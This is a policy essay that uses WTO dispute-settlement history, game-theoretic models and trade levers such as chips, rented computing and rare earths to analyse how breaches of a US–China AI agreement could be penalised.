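Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If an illegal import ban costs Brazil $300 million a year in exports, Brazil may block imports worth $300 million a year. For banned export subsidies, a separate agreement allows "appropriate countermeasures", which arbitrators have sometimes set above the harm.

The winner should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred. All goods count as one sector, so a government can answer a tariff on steel with a tariff on orange juice. If retaliation in the same sector is not "practicable or effective", the winner can turn to another sector under the same agreement. If that would not work either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it can turn to another WTO agreement, for example by suspending patent protection in response to a breach over services. Trade lawyers call this cross-retaliation. Both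 the breach and the retaliation must fall under WTO agreements, so the WTO could not authorise a tariff as punishment for breaking an AI treaty.

The winner of a dispute gets nothing for past harm. Arbitrators measure harm from the compliance deadline, so a member can break a rule for years and face no retaliation if it stops just before then. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster called this the "remedy gap" in a 2011 article. Retaliation must also end once the loser removes the offending measure or the two sides settle.

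Finally, members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules. In March 1999, during a dispute over bananas, the United States began demanding security for higher duties on European goods before arbitrators had finished calculating how much it could impose. The Europeans complained, and a panel found that the United States had broken the rules by acting too early.

### What retaliation achieved

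In the most prominent cases, arbitrators usually allowed much less than the winner had asked for:

| Complainant and dispute | Requested per year | Authorised per year | Time from complaint to authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: EU banana rules | $520 million | $191.4 million | 3 years |
| Ecuador: EU banana rules | $450 million | $201.6 million | 4 years |
| EU: US Foreign Sales Corporations | $4.04 billion | $4.04 billion | 5½ years |
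| Brazil: US cotton subsidies | $2.68 billion | $294.7 million at first | 7 years |
| Antigua: US gambling laws | $3.44 billion | $21 million | 10 years |
| United States: Airbus subsidies | $7–10 billion | $7.5 billion | 15 years |
| EU: Boeing subsidies | Up to $12 billion | $4.0 billion | 15 years |

The clearest case of a successful threat is not in the table because the dispute ended before anyone retaliated. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel as a temporary "safeguard" for American steelmakers. The EU prepared tariffs on about $2 billion of American exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *European Trade Retaliation* (2006), the EU chose goods from states that could decide the next presidential election, such as citrus fruit from Florida. The rules on safeguards let the EU act soon after a final ruling, without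 arbitration over the amount of retaliation.

The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, days before Europe's retaliatory tariffs were due to start. American manufacturers that bought steel had also complained about the cost, so the threat of retaliation was probably not the only reason. Even so, American steelmakers had received 21 months of illegal protection, and the United States was not penalised for it.

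The threat of retaliation alone did not resolve the dispute over Foreign Sales Corporations, subsidiaries through which American exporters avoided tax on part of their income. The arbitrators let the EU retaliate up to roughly the full annual value of the tax break. The EU waited for Congress to act, then imposed a 5 per cent duty on $4 billion of American goods in March 2004 and added one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax break in October, and the EU lifted its duties in January 2005.

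The new law, however, kept some benefits for existing contracts, and the WTO ruled against those too. Congress repealed them in May 2006, five days before the EU was due to reimpose its duties. Both the duties and the later threat to reimpose them seem to have changed American conduct. The duties had reached 14 per cent, which on $4 billion of trade comes to at most $560 million a year, far less than the EU could have imposed. The monthly increases gave legislators a reason to hurry while leaving them time to pass a bill.

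The banana dispute had a less lasting result. European rules favoured bananas from former colonies over Latin American ones, many of which American companies sold. The United States imposed 100 per cent tariffs, and the EU agreed on new rules with the United States and Ecuador in April 2001, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS27*. Ecuador had permission to suspend European intellectual property rights but never used it. It was soon unhappy with the new rules too, and a compliance panel heard its complaint in 2007 and 2008, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas*. The two sides reached a lasting settlement only in December 2009.

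Brazil got money rather than full compliance when it challenged American cotton subsidies at the WTO. The WTO found in 2005 that several of the subsidies broke its rules, and in 2008 that the United States had not done enough to fix them. In 2009 arbitrators authorised Brazil to retaliate for about a ninth of the amount it had requested. The authorised amount was $147.3 million a year plus a sum calculated from each year's export credit guarantees, which brought the total to $829.3 million by 2010. Brazil planned to impose $591 million of this through tariffs on goods and the rest by suspending American intellectual property rights, according to USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*.

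The threat of tariffs led the two governments to an understanding six days before the tariffs were due to start. The United States agreed to raise the fees for its export guarantees. It also agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, as compensation for its subsidies to American farmers, most of which continued. In 2014 the United States made a final payment of $300 million, and Brazil dropped the case.

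Antigua and Barbuda, the smallest complainant, got the least. The country of about 80,000 people had built an online betting industry, which American laws kept out of the American market. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that its restrictions on remote betting on horse races applied equally to American companies. Antigua put its loss at $3.44 billion a year, almost 7,000 times the American estimate of about $500,000.

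In their 2007 decision, the WTO arbitrators struggled to find a figure between the two sides' estimates, and wrote that they were on "shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". They made two estimates of Antigua's lost American revenue, $304 million and $196 million a year. They then removed the losses they attributed to competition, kept the 11 per cent they attributed to horse racing, and added some growth. The average of the two results was $21 million a year.

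Antigua argued that tariffs would be useless, because even if it stopped all trade with the United States, American exports would fall by less than 0.02 per cent. The arbitrators agreed that it could suspend protection of US intellectual property instead, and the WTO authorised this in January 2013, as IP-Watch's *WTO Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013) reported. Antigua never suspended that protection, and the United States did not open its market. In 2025 the Antiguan government said that a settlement might take "another generation", according to the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

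The Airbus and Boeing disputes were between equals, the United States and the EU. The United States put tariffs on European aircraft, wine and cheese in October 2019, and the EU responded with its own authorised tariffs in November 2020. By then each side had changed some of the disputed support. Washington State had repealed a tax break for Boeing, and France and Spain had changed the terms of loans to Airbus. In June 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years and agreed to work together against subsidies in countries such as China. By that time, both aircraft makers were already selling airliners they had developed with the disputed money.

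### Evidence from many disputes

Famous cases are a poor guide to how well threats work, because a threat that works early leaves little public record. Busch and Reinhardt estimated in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2000) that about three-fifths of disputes under the GATT and the WTO ended before a panel ruled. They also found that complainants were most likely to win full concessions in early settlements. Retaliation would have been years away in these disputes, so the defendants probably also wanted to avoid a public finding that they had broken the rules.

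The complainant's ability to retaliate still matters. In *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2004), Bown studied disputes between 1973 and 1998 and measured success by how far the defendant opened its market. Defendants opened their markets further when the complainant bought a larger share of their exports and so had more trade to restrict. In later work, Bown found that countries with little power to retaliate were also less likely to bring a case, so the disputes on record leave out many of the weakest potential complainants.

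Studies disagree about how much WTO rulings increase trade. In *What Is Litigation in the World Trade Organization Worth?* (2015), Bechtel and Sattler found that a complainant's exports in the disputed sector rose by about $10.5 billion in the three years after a panel ruling. In *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?* (2016), Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc looked more narrowly at the disputed products and found no general increase in the defendant's imports. A government can repeal an illegal measure and protect the same industry in another way. An AI developer could similarly move a forbidden project to a part of its work that the treaty did not cover.

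Powerful members can also go decades without complying with a ruling. According to *WTO Dispute Settlement* (Grimmett, 2012), the United States had 14 cases in 2012 in which it had not complied or the dispute remained partly unresolved. Members have to keep reporting on their progress in such cases. In April 2026 the United States was still reporting on a 2001 ruling on Japanese steel, in the 269th addendum to its report. It said that the administration would confer with Congress (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

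The United States and China can each seriously harm the other, which by Bown's measure favours enforcement. But each could also endure a penalty for a long time if it thought the breach was worth it.

### A penalty or a price

The rule of equivalence does not settle the purpose of retaliation. A penalty meant to make the loser comply should be larger than the benefit of the breach, while one meant to restore the balance between the two sides should match the harm, even if the loser then chooses to continue the breach.

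Schwartz and Sykes defended the second view in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the World Trade Organization* (2002). They drew on efficient breach in contract law, under which a party may break a contract if it pays for the harm. Suppose that an illegal tariff is worth $100 million a year to the American government, in political support as well as money, and costs Brazil $60 million. If the United States pays Brazil $60 million and keeps the tariff, Brazil is no worse off and the United States is better off. A penalty of $150 million would lead the United States to drop the tariff, giving up $100 million to spare Brazil a $60 million loss. On this view, the WTO's limits on retaliation are useful because they stop angry governments from punishing too much.

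The legal text fits this view poorly. Under it, retaliation is temporary, and neither retaliation nor compensation is preferred to full compliance. John Jackson, a leading trade lawyer, argued in 2004 that members therefore have a legal duty to comply and no right to accept retaliation or pay compensation instead. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that WTO arbitrators treat compliance as the general purpose of retaliation but usually give priority to rebalancing when they set the amount. The Foreign Sales Corporations award was unusual because the arbitrators emphasised the incentive to comply, as Howse and Neven note in *United States—Tax Treatment for "Foreign Sales Corporations"*.

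WTO members have sometimes accepted retaliation instead of complying with a ruling. The EU bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the WTO ruled in 1998 that it had not justified the ban scientifically. A year later, the United States imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $116 million of European goods. The EU kept the ban and put up with the tariffs until 2009, when the United States accepted a larger quota for hormone-free beef instead. The EU accepted retaliation to keep a stricter safety rule, whereas a government that did so under an AI treaty would be breaking a safety rule.

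The payoffs in the earlier table show why that would be dangerous. When one side breaks out and the other waits, the victim's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.6, a loss of 1.9. If victory were worth 5 to the violator instead of 3.2, it could compensate the victim in full and still have 3.1, compared with 2.5 for complying. By the reasoning of efficient breach, both parties would be at least as well off as before. But every other country would face a higher risk of a catastrophe that no payment could make up for, without having agreed to that risk or received anything for it.

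A penalty equal to the harm also fails to deter when breaches are secret. WTO members usually publish their tariffs and subsidies, so a complainant rarely has to discover them. If a secret breakout had only a one in three chance of discovery, a penalty of 1.9 would average 0.63, which is less than the 0.7 the violator gains even with the original payoffs. The penalty would have to be larger than the harm to make up for the breaches that nobody finds.

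The legal economist Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that officials should charge a price for an activity if they can measure its harm but don't know how much of it is right. If they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm, they should set a standard and punish any breach severely. By this test, a cap on training runs should be a standard, because negotiators can agree on a number of operations, but nobody knows whether exceeding it adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster or a 0.001 per cent risk. Penalties matched to those two risks would differ a thousandfold.

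### Appeals that nobody can hear

An appeal needs three Appellate Body members, and the WTO's membership appoints them by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments for several years, and on 11 December 2019 only one member remained, whose term ended a year later.

Losing governments can once again block retaliation, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and they cannot authorise retaliation without an adopted report. A government that loses can therefore stop a case indefinitely by appealing, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the United States made such an appeal against a panel ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, in a case brought by China. At the same meeting, it blocked a proposal to fill the Appellate Body vacancies, the 95th time it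 had done so, according to Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Kanth's account of the June meeting reports that the count had reached 98 and that 130 members supported the proposal.

American officials say the Appellate Body made new rules that Congress never approved. In April 2026 they said members would first have to consider "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system". Other members accept some of the criticism but want the body working while they negotiate. The EU, China and several dozen others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. The United States has not joined, so this arrangement does not cover disputes between the two AI powers.

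The rest of the procedure still works when the losing party does not block it. In early 2026 Indonesia asked to retaliate against the EU in a dispute over rules on palm-oil fuels, and the EU formally objected, according to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). But the largest trade conflicts now take place mostly outside the system. In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other without waiting for a ruling.

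Governments can also avoid the rules by invoking security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. In its *U.S. Statements at the November 22, 2017, DSB Meeting* (2017), the United States called issues of national security political and unsuitable for WTO adjudication. A panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that panels can check whether there is an emergency and whether the member is acting in good faith, though it accepted Russia's defence. In December 2022 other panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify for the exception, and the United States appealed those rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals.

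A similar security exception in an AI treaty could excuse almost any breach. The American and Chinese governments both treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, so either could describe a training run above the treaty's limit as necessary for its defence. A withdrawal notice requirement like those in arms control treaties would be safer, because a state that used it would at least have to announce that it was leaving.

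### What would carry over to AI

Equivalence works in trade because harm has a market value, though the Antiguan award shows that the calculation can still be rough. Nobody could put a believable dollar figure on a failure to test a model for biological weapons capabilities. For compute commitments, however, negotiators could measure equivalence in operations. If the cap were 10²⁸ operations and a Chinese training run used 3 × 10²⁸, American developers would be entitled to one run of the same size. For breaches of evaluation and deployment commitments, the treaty could set penalties in advance, as Brazil's formula partly did, so nobody would have to estimate the harm during a crisis.

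The WTO's timetable would be too slow for a breach that has to be answered within months. Even if everyone met every deadline, three consecutive ten-month training runs could finish before the WTO authorised a response. The ban on acting before a ruling causes most of the delay. In urgent cases, an AI treaty would have to let states respond first and have a panel review the case afterwards. Panels with fixed deadlines could still handle slower disputes, such as whether a testing method met the agreed standard.

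Trade retaliation also relies on the harm ending when the breach ends. Once Congress repealed the export tax break, European companies faced no new harm from it, so the EU could reasonably lift its duties without seeking redress for earlier harm. But a forbidden model remains useful after its training run ends, as the airliners remained useful to Airbus and Boeing. If retaliation ended as soon as the run did, the violator would keep its advantage. The treaty would have to define what undoes a breach, such as deleting the model under inspection or pausing until the other side had caught up. Neither is fully reliable, since a developer could hide a copy.

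WTO members have brought more than 600 complaints since 1995, and most large members have both won and lost. The EU accepted the steel and tax rulings as settlements of single disputes within a much larger relationship, and it expected the United States to obey other rulings. Two AI powers bound by a single cap would have few such dealings, and either might expect one breach to decide the contest. Negotiators could create more regular dealings by adding small, frequent duties, such as monthly chip declarations and incident reports. These would give the two governments chances to settle minor breaches before they faced a serious one, though they would not make a decisive breakout less tempting.

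A neutral arbiter is the hardest requirement to meet, though the WTO's experience suggests how to protect one. If the parties to a dispute can't agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them, so panels kept working while the Appellate Body emptied. An AI treaty could give the same power to an official whom both governments had accepted in advance, and it could keep a panel's ruling in force during an appeal. The United States and China would probably each want a veto over the appointments and the rulings, because neither much trusts outside judges on security. If they insisted on a veto, each government would have to judge the other's conduct for itself.

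## Answering an AI breach with chips, tariffs and minerals

A government that concludes for itself that the other side broke the cap may not want to respond by lifting its own, because it fears the race that could follow. It could instead use cross-issue retaliation, such as restricting chips or minerals. This relies on issue linkage, which means making conduct in one field depend on conduct in another.

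### When a second relationship helps

Economists worked out the logic by studying cartels. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that firms that meet in several markets can sometimes keep prices high more easily than firms that meet in one. A firm that expects rivals to answer a price cut in one market by retaliating in all of them has no reason to cheat in only one, so it weighs the total gain from cheating everywhere against the total future loss. In some markets the future loss is larger than it needs to be to prevent cheating, and this slack can make up for markets where the loss would be too small on its own.

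Suppose a government gives the next period a quarter of the weight of the present one (δ = 0.25), which is below the minimum of 0.32 for the cap to hold. Breaking the cap gains it 0.7 at once and costs it 1.5 in every later period, but those later losses are worth only 0.5 today. Suppose also that the two governments have a trade truce that is just as valuable and less tempting to break:

| | Gain from breaking | Future loss, valued today | Result |
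|---|---|---|---|
| AI cap alone | 0.7 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Trade truce alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | Holds |
| Cap and truce linked | 0.9 | 1.0 | Both hold |
| Linked, with a more tempting breakout | 1.5 | 1.0 | Both fail |

The last row shows that linking can destroy a truce that would have survived on its own. If a secret lead in AI were worth more, so that breaking the cap gained 1.3, a government would break the cap despite the link. It would then lose the truce anyway, so it would break that too. Bernheim and Whinston also proved that linking identical markets adds nothing, because neither market has spare deterrence to make up for a shortfall in the other.

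Nuno Limão applied the idea to treaties in *Trade policy, cross-border externalities and lobbies* (2005), which studies agreements that tie trade to problems such as pollution. If the two policies do not affect each other's value to a government, linking them increases cooperation in one at the expense of the other. Linking them can increase cooperation in both if cooperation in one makes cooperation in the other more valuable. Soybeans would not meet that condition, but chips might, because the United States has less to fear from selling chips to China if China is keeping to a cap.

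If AI enforcement were linked to trade, wrongly finding a breach would interrupt trade as well. In the earlier example of monthly reviews, a government that waited for two independent alarms still had a 3 per cent chance of making this mistake each year, or 26 per cent over ten years. The link would also let a government angry about steel threaten to leave the AI cap. It is doubtful how much slack the trade relationship has left after the tariff and rare-earth exchange of 2025.

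### What a penalty adds to deterrence

In Gan's model, a violator that the other side catches in time has nothing worse to fear than a renewed race. Suppose it also suffers a penalty K from outside the race, such as the loss of chips or export markets, so that it gets R−K instead of R. A secret advance is then worth no more than complying if

m ≥ ln[(T−R+K)/(C−R+K)] / w,

where m is again the number of findings per month and w the response window in months. This extension and the results below are not Gan's. They assume that the penalty is certain to follow a finding and costs the sender nothing.

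| Penalty K | Detection chance needed | Shortest workable window | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.4 months | about 25.7 |
| 1 | 22% | 4.4 months | about 30.6 |
| 2 | 17% | 3.3 months | 31.8 |

A penalty of 1, two-thirds of the 1.5 by which each country prefers restraint to a race, would extend the pause by almost a year. Doubling the penalty would add little more, because a breakout after month 31.8 would come too late to succeed.

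The assumptions make the result look better than it is. If Chinese officials thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the United States would carry out the penalty, a penalty of 1 would deter them only as much as a certain penalty of 0.5. They would have reason to doubt it, because the United States would be acting after the breach had already happened, and the penalty would cost American companies money. A threat to cut off chips is easier to believe than a threat to impose an equally costly tariff, because cutting off chips also benefits the country imposing the penalty by slowing the violator down.

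Penalties from another field matter most when a race is so dangerous that the victim would not restart it. A violator that gets caught then keeps T and loses only K. To deter it, the chance of detection has to be at least (T−C)/K, or 0.7/K, so a penalty below 0.7 would not be enough even if every breach were detected. At the highest rate of monitoring that both countries would pay for, the chance of detection within 12 months is 49 per cent, so K would have to be at least about 1.4. Trade penalties could therefore replace the threat to race only if they hurt the violator almost as much as the race would.

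### What each side could withhold in December 2026

A supplier has leverage when its customer cannot easily go elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its partners' dependence on trade into political power. It also draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state controlling the centre of an economic network can deny rivals access (the "chokepoint effect") and gather information from whatever passes through (the "panopticon effect").

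The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Lever and sender | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to the sender | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** (United States) | Months, since delivered chips keep working | Licences within days, deliveries within months | Lost sales and fees | Partial now, better within several years |
| **Chipmaking machines, parts and repairs** (United States, Netherlands, Japan) | Months for parts, years for new machines | Good for repairs, poor for lost production | High for toolmakers, and allies have to agree | Several years, longest for advanced lithography |
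| **Rented computing** (United States) | Hours to days | Hours to days | Lost rent, and less sight of Chinese work | Months to years |
| **Use of AI models** (United States) | Hours | Hours, except for published weights | Small | Chinese models, almost at once |
| **Market access** (both) | Days to months | Quick in law, but customers may not return | Higher prices and counter-tariffs | Other markets, within a few years |
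| **Rare earths and magnets** (China) | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Licences within days | Small at first, larger if customers leave for good | Several years for new mines and refineries |

**Chips.** In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. The government also announced a 25 per cent fee on the sales. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing rated the H200 six times better than the best chip then available in China. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. At an illustrative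 $25,000 each, those orders would bring in $50 billion and the fee $12.5 billion, which the United States would give up if it stopped the sales.

Chinese officials were less eager than the companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they had signalled that customers would have to keep using Huawei's chips, with foreign ones filling the gaps. An article in The National Interest, *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025), went further, arguing that China did not want the chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls raised Chinese developers' costs and uncertainty, and that the developers adapted with permitted hardware, better software and models that need less computing. An American threat to stop selling chips therefore becomes weaker each year as China prepares for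 it.

A ban on selling China new chipmaking machines would take years to reduce its output of chips. Suppliers could slow its existing factories much sooner by withholding spare parts and engineers, but the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to join in, and both countries have companies with large Chinese customers.

**Rented computing.** Chinese companies have been able to use chips abroad that they could not buy. In May, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to firms headquartered in China, including those firms' units in other countries. The firms could still rent time in somebody else's data centre, a loophole that a rule in force since 19 November is meant to close. In its announcement, BIS credits the text of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

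Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a single unit are counted together. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

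Cutting off rented computing has practical advantages as a penalty. An operator can disconnect a customer in hours and reconnect it just as fast, and no chips stay behind in China. The drawback is the loss of the panopticon effect, which is the operator's ability to see who is renting its chips and how heavily they use them. Work that moves to a data centre inside China is harder to watch.

**Models.** American developers can refuse Chinese customers immediately, but Chinese models are only months behind, and nobody can take back published weights. Both governments are also giving up this leverage. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), American policy up to July promoted open-weight models while restricting chip supplies to rivals, and Chinese policy promoted open-source communities abroad. The November rule removed the American export category for model weights.

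An American president can raise some tariffs within days, though others require an investigation first. Restricting trade hurts both countries. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that full decoupling from China would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Tariff threats also become less effective with repeated use. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that the American habit of pausing tariffs for 90 days at a time was losing its credibility as leverage.

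China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets in motors, disk drives and weapons. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) writes that China's export controls on rare earths "spooked" the Trump administration into a détente over technology. China could therefore credibly threaten to restrict exports if the United States breached an AI agreement, but it could use the same threat to resist a penalty for its own breach.

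### Trade throttling, and the penalty already in use

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using trade to sustain an AI agreement, which they call "trade throttling". They think China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that restrains both countries.

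Unlike a penalty for breaking a deal, a threat made to obtain one makes having no deal worse. In Gan's terms, it lowers China's R. If throttling lowered R by 1, China would accept monitoring of up to about 0.093 findings per month instead of 0.056. The American limit would stay at 0.056, so the agreement would include no extra monitoring unless the United States also had more to lose or China paid a larger share of the monitoring costs. Throttling would help deter breaches only if it stopped while China complied and resumed after a breach.

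The main objection concerns that second condition. The United States cannot withdraw, as a penalty, a benefit that it already withholds for other reasons. It decided not to sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips when there was no AI agreement for China to break, and it restricted rented computing in November to stop Chinese companies from getting around older controls. If it blocked everything that mattered, China's access to chips would be the same whether it complied or cheated, and K in the formula would be zero.

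American controls are not yet that complete. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. The United States could therefore still threaten to take away roughly half the computing China would otherwise have.

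How long this leverage lasts depends on how quickly China's own chip factories expand. If they expand slowly, Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030 under strict controls, and 5 times as much under a looser policy that sends Chinese demand through American cloud companies. If they expand quickly, the figures are 5 and 3. Assuming American computing power is the same under both policies, strict controls would leave China with about 70 per cent less computing power than the looser policy if its factories expand slowly, and about 40 per cent less if they expand quickly.

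Some Americans would rather use the controls now than save them as a threat. As Rhodium Group summarises their argument, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, whether or not China has agreed to. Gan's model gives this some support. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Slower growth would also make the response window shrink more slowly. A permanent restriction therefore gives the leader more time to answer a breach, but chips that are withheld permanently cannot also be used as a threat to make a breach less attractive.

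Chinese officials appear to read permanent restrictions as an American attempt to dominate AI. In a September essay, Amodei asked the American government to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers quoted by the state-run Global Times, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

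Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Two months later, the United States did restrict remote access. No evidence connects the restriction to the post, but it would hardly have changed the minds of Chinese officials who had taken the post as a guide to American intentions. If the United States later described the same restriction as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement, those officials would probably think it was making an excuse for a policy it already had.

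The United States could make the threat meaningful by first giving China something to lose. AI Frontiers suggests tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, which would keep the American advantage fixed rather than as large as possible. In an AI agreement, that advantage could shrink a little with each year of verified compliance and return to its old size after a breach. This arrangement would also address Goldstein and Salib's point about second place. At present, the US government sells access to chips, and a fee gives China no reason to keep a promise about AI. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the government as auctioning chips to the highest bidder with no coherent strategy.

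China might take the chips and then cheat. An essay for CFR before the Beijing summit rated China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low. Renting computing to China reduces this risk because the United States can provide it in instalments. If each month's access depended on the previous month's inspections, China could gain at most a month of computing by cheating, whereas a delivered chip works for years. The United States might keep its restrictions whatever the inspectors found, so China would want similar protection, for example by issuing mineral licences month by month.

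### How large a response should be

International law requires a response to be commensurate with the injury, but a secret training run may cause no injury that can be measured in money. It raises the risk of a disaster or reduces another country's lead.

Negotiators could base the size of a response on expected harm, which is the added risk multiplied by the damage. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. A breach that added a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would then do $340 billion of expected harm to the United States, about three-quarters of the value of the goods it imported from China in 2024. If Chinese officials put the chance at one in 10 million, they would estimate the harm at $340 million. Both sides could defend their figure, so this method would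 justify almost any response.

The violator's gain is easier to measure, at least for compute commitments. Suppose a Chinese developer exceeds the cap by 10²⁶ operations. At the earlier assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the excess took about 69 million chip-hours. The United States could withhold the same amount by suspending Chinese access to 50,000 similar rented chips for 58 days. If inspectors catch only one such breach in three, the suspension would have to last 174 days to remove the average gain from cheating. A Chinese lawyer could object that this is three times the injury, so the treaty would have to explicitly allow the multiple.

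Lost lead time is harder to restore. Suppose the breach gained China three months of progress and the penalty halved its computing. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles research speed, so China would still work at about 71 per cent of its original speed. The penalty would need to last about ten months to cancel that gain, and longer once we count what China learned from American work in the meantime. If the forbidden model helped to design better models during those ten months, the penalty might never cancel it.

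A schedule that the parties fix in advance avoids measuring anything during a crisis. It could pair different measures that hurt each side about equally, since the two countries depend on each other for different things:

| Breach | American response to a Chinese breach | Chinese response to an American breach |
|---|---|---|
| Test results more than a week late | No new chip licences until they arrive | No new mineral licences until they arrive |
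| Training run above the cap | Suspension of rented computing worth three times the excess | Suspension of listed mineral exports for the same number of days |
| Release of forbidden weights | Extra 10 per cent tariff on listed goods for a year | The same |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | No chips or rented computing until they enter | No rare earths or magnets for the chip industry until they enter |

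The entries are illustrative. With such a schedule, officials would still have to argue about whether a breach had occurred, which is hard, but they could then act without also arguing about how much to retaliate. WTO arbitrators spend months on that question because they have to make retaliation equivalent to the harm.

A schedule of penalties goes out of date, however. A suspension of chip sales that would be painful in 2027 might do little harm once Huawei could fill the orders, so negotiators would have to review the penalties every year or so. If a penalty fell below the gain from a breach, a government could accept the penalty and still benefit from the breach. Penalties could also be too severe. A Chinese government facing the loss of all rented computing over one disputed inspection might prefer to leave the treaty.

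### When a group does the punishing

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Its members agreed to ban imports of the main chemicals from those countries starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, and to restrict trade in products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these measures changed the incentive to join. An outsider lost little trade while few countries belonged, but staying out became expensive once most of the market was inside. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and members hardly had to use the trade restrictions.

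Financial aid also helped, starting in 1990 with a fund that paid poorer countries the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported international aid to close its factories. The factories stopped production by the end of 2000. Russia could no longer afford to convert its industry, so it wanted the help the others were offering.

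A later breach was more like a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Although the other members imposed no trade penalty, the Chinese government inspected factories and punished producers, and emissions soon fell. But the government had little to gain from defending a few illegal foam makers, and it would have far more to gain from a secret AI project of its own.

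William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) simulates 15 regions that each decide whether to join such a group. Members of the club charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same small tariff on everything they import from non-members. Without a tariff, no club lasts. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brings in nearly every region. At $50, bringing them in takes a tariff of about 5 per cent, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff doesn't attract broad membership.

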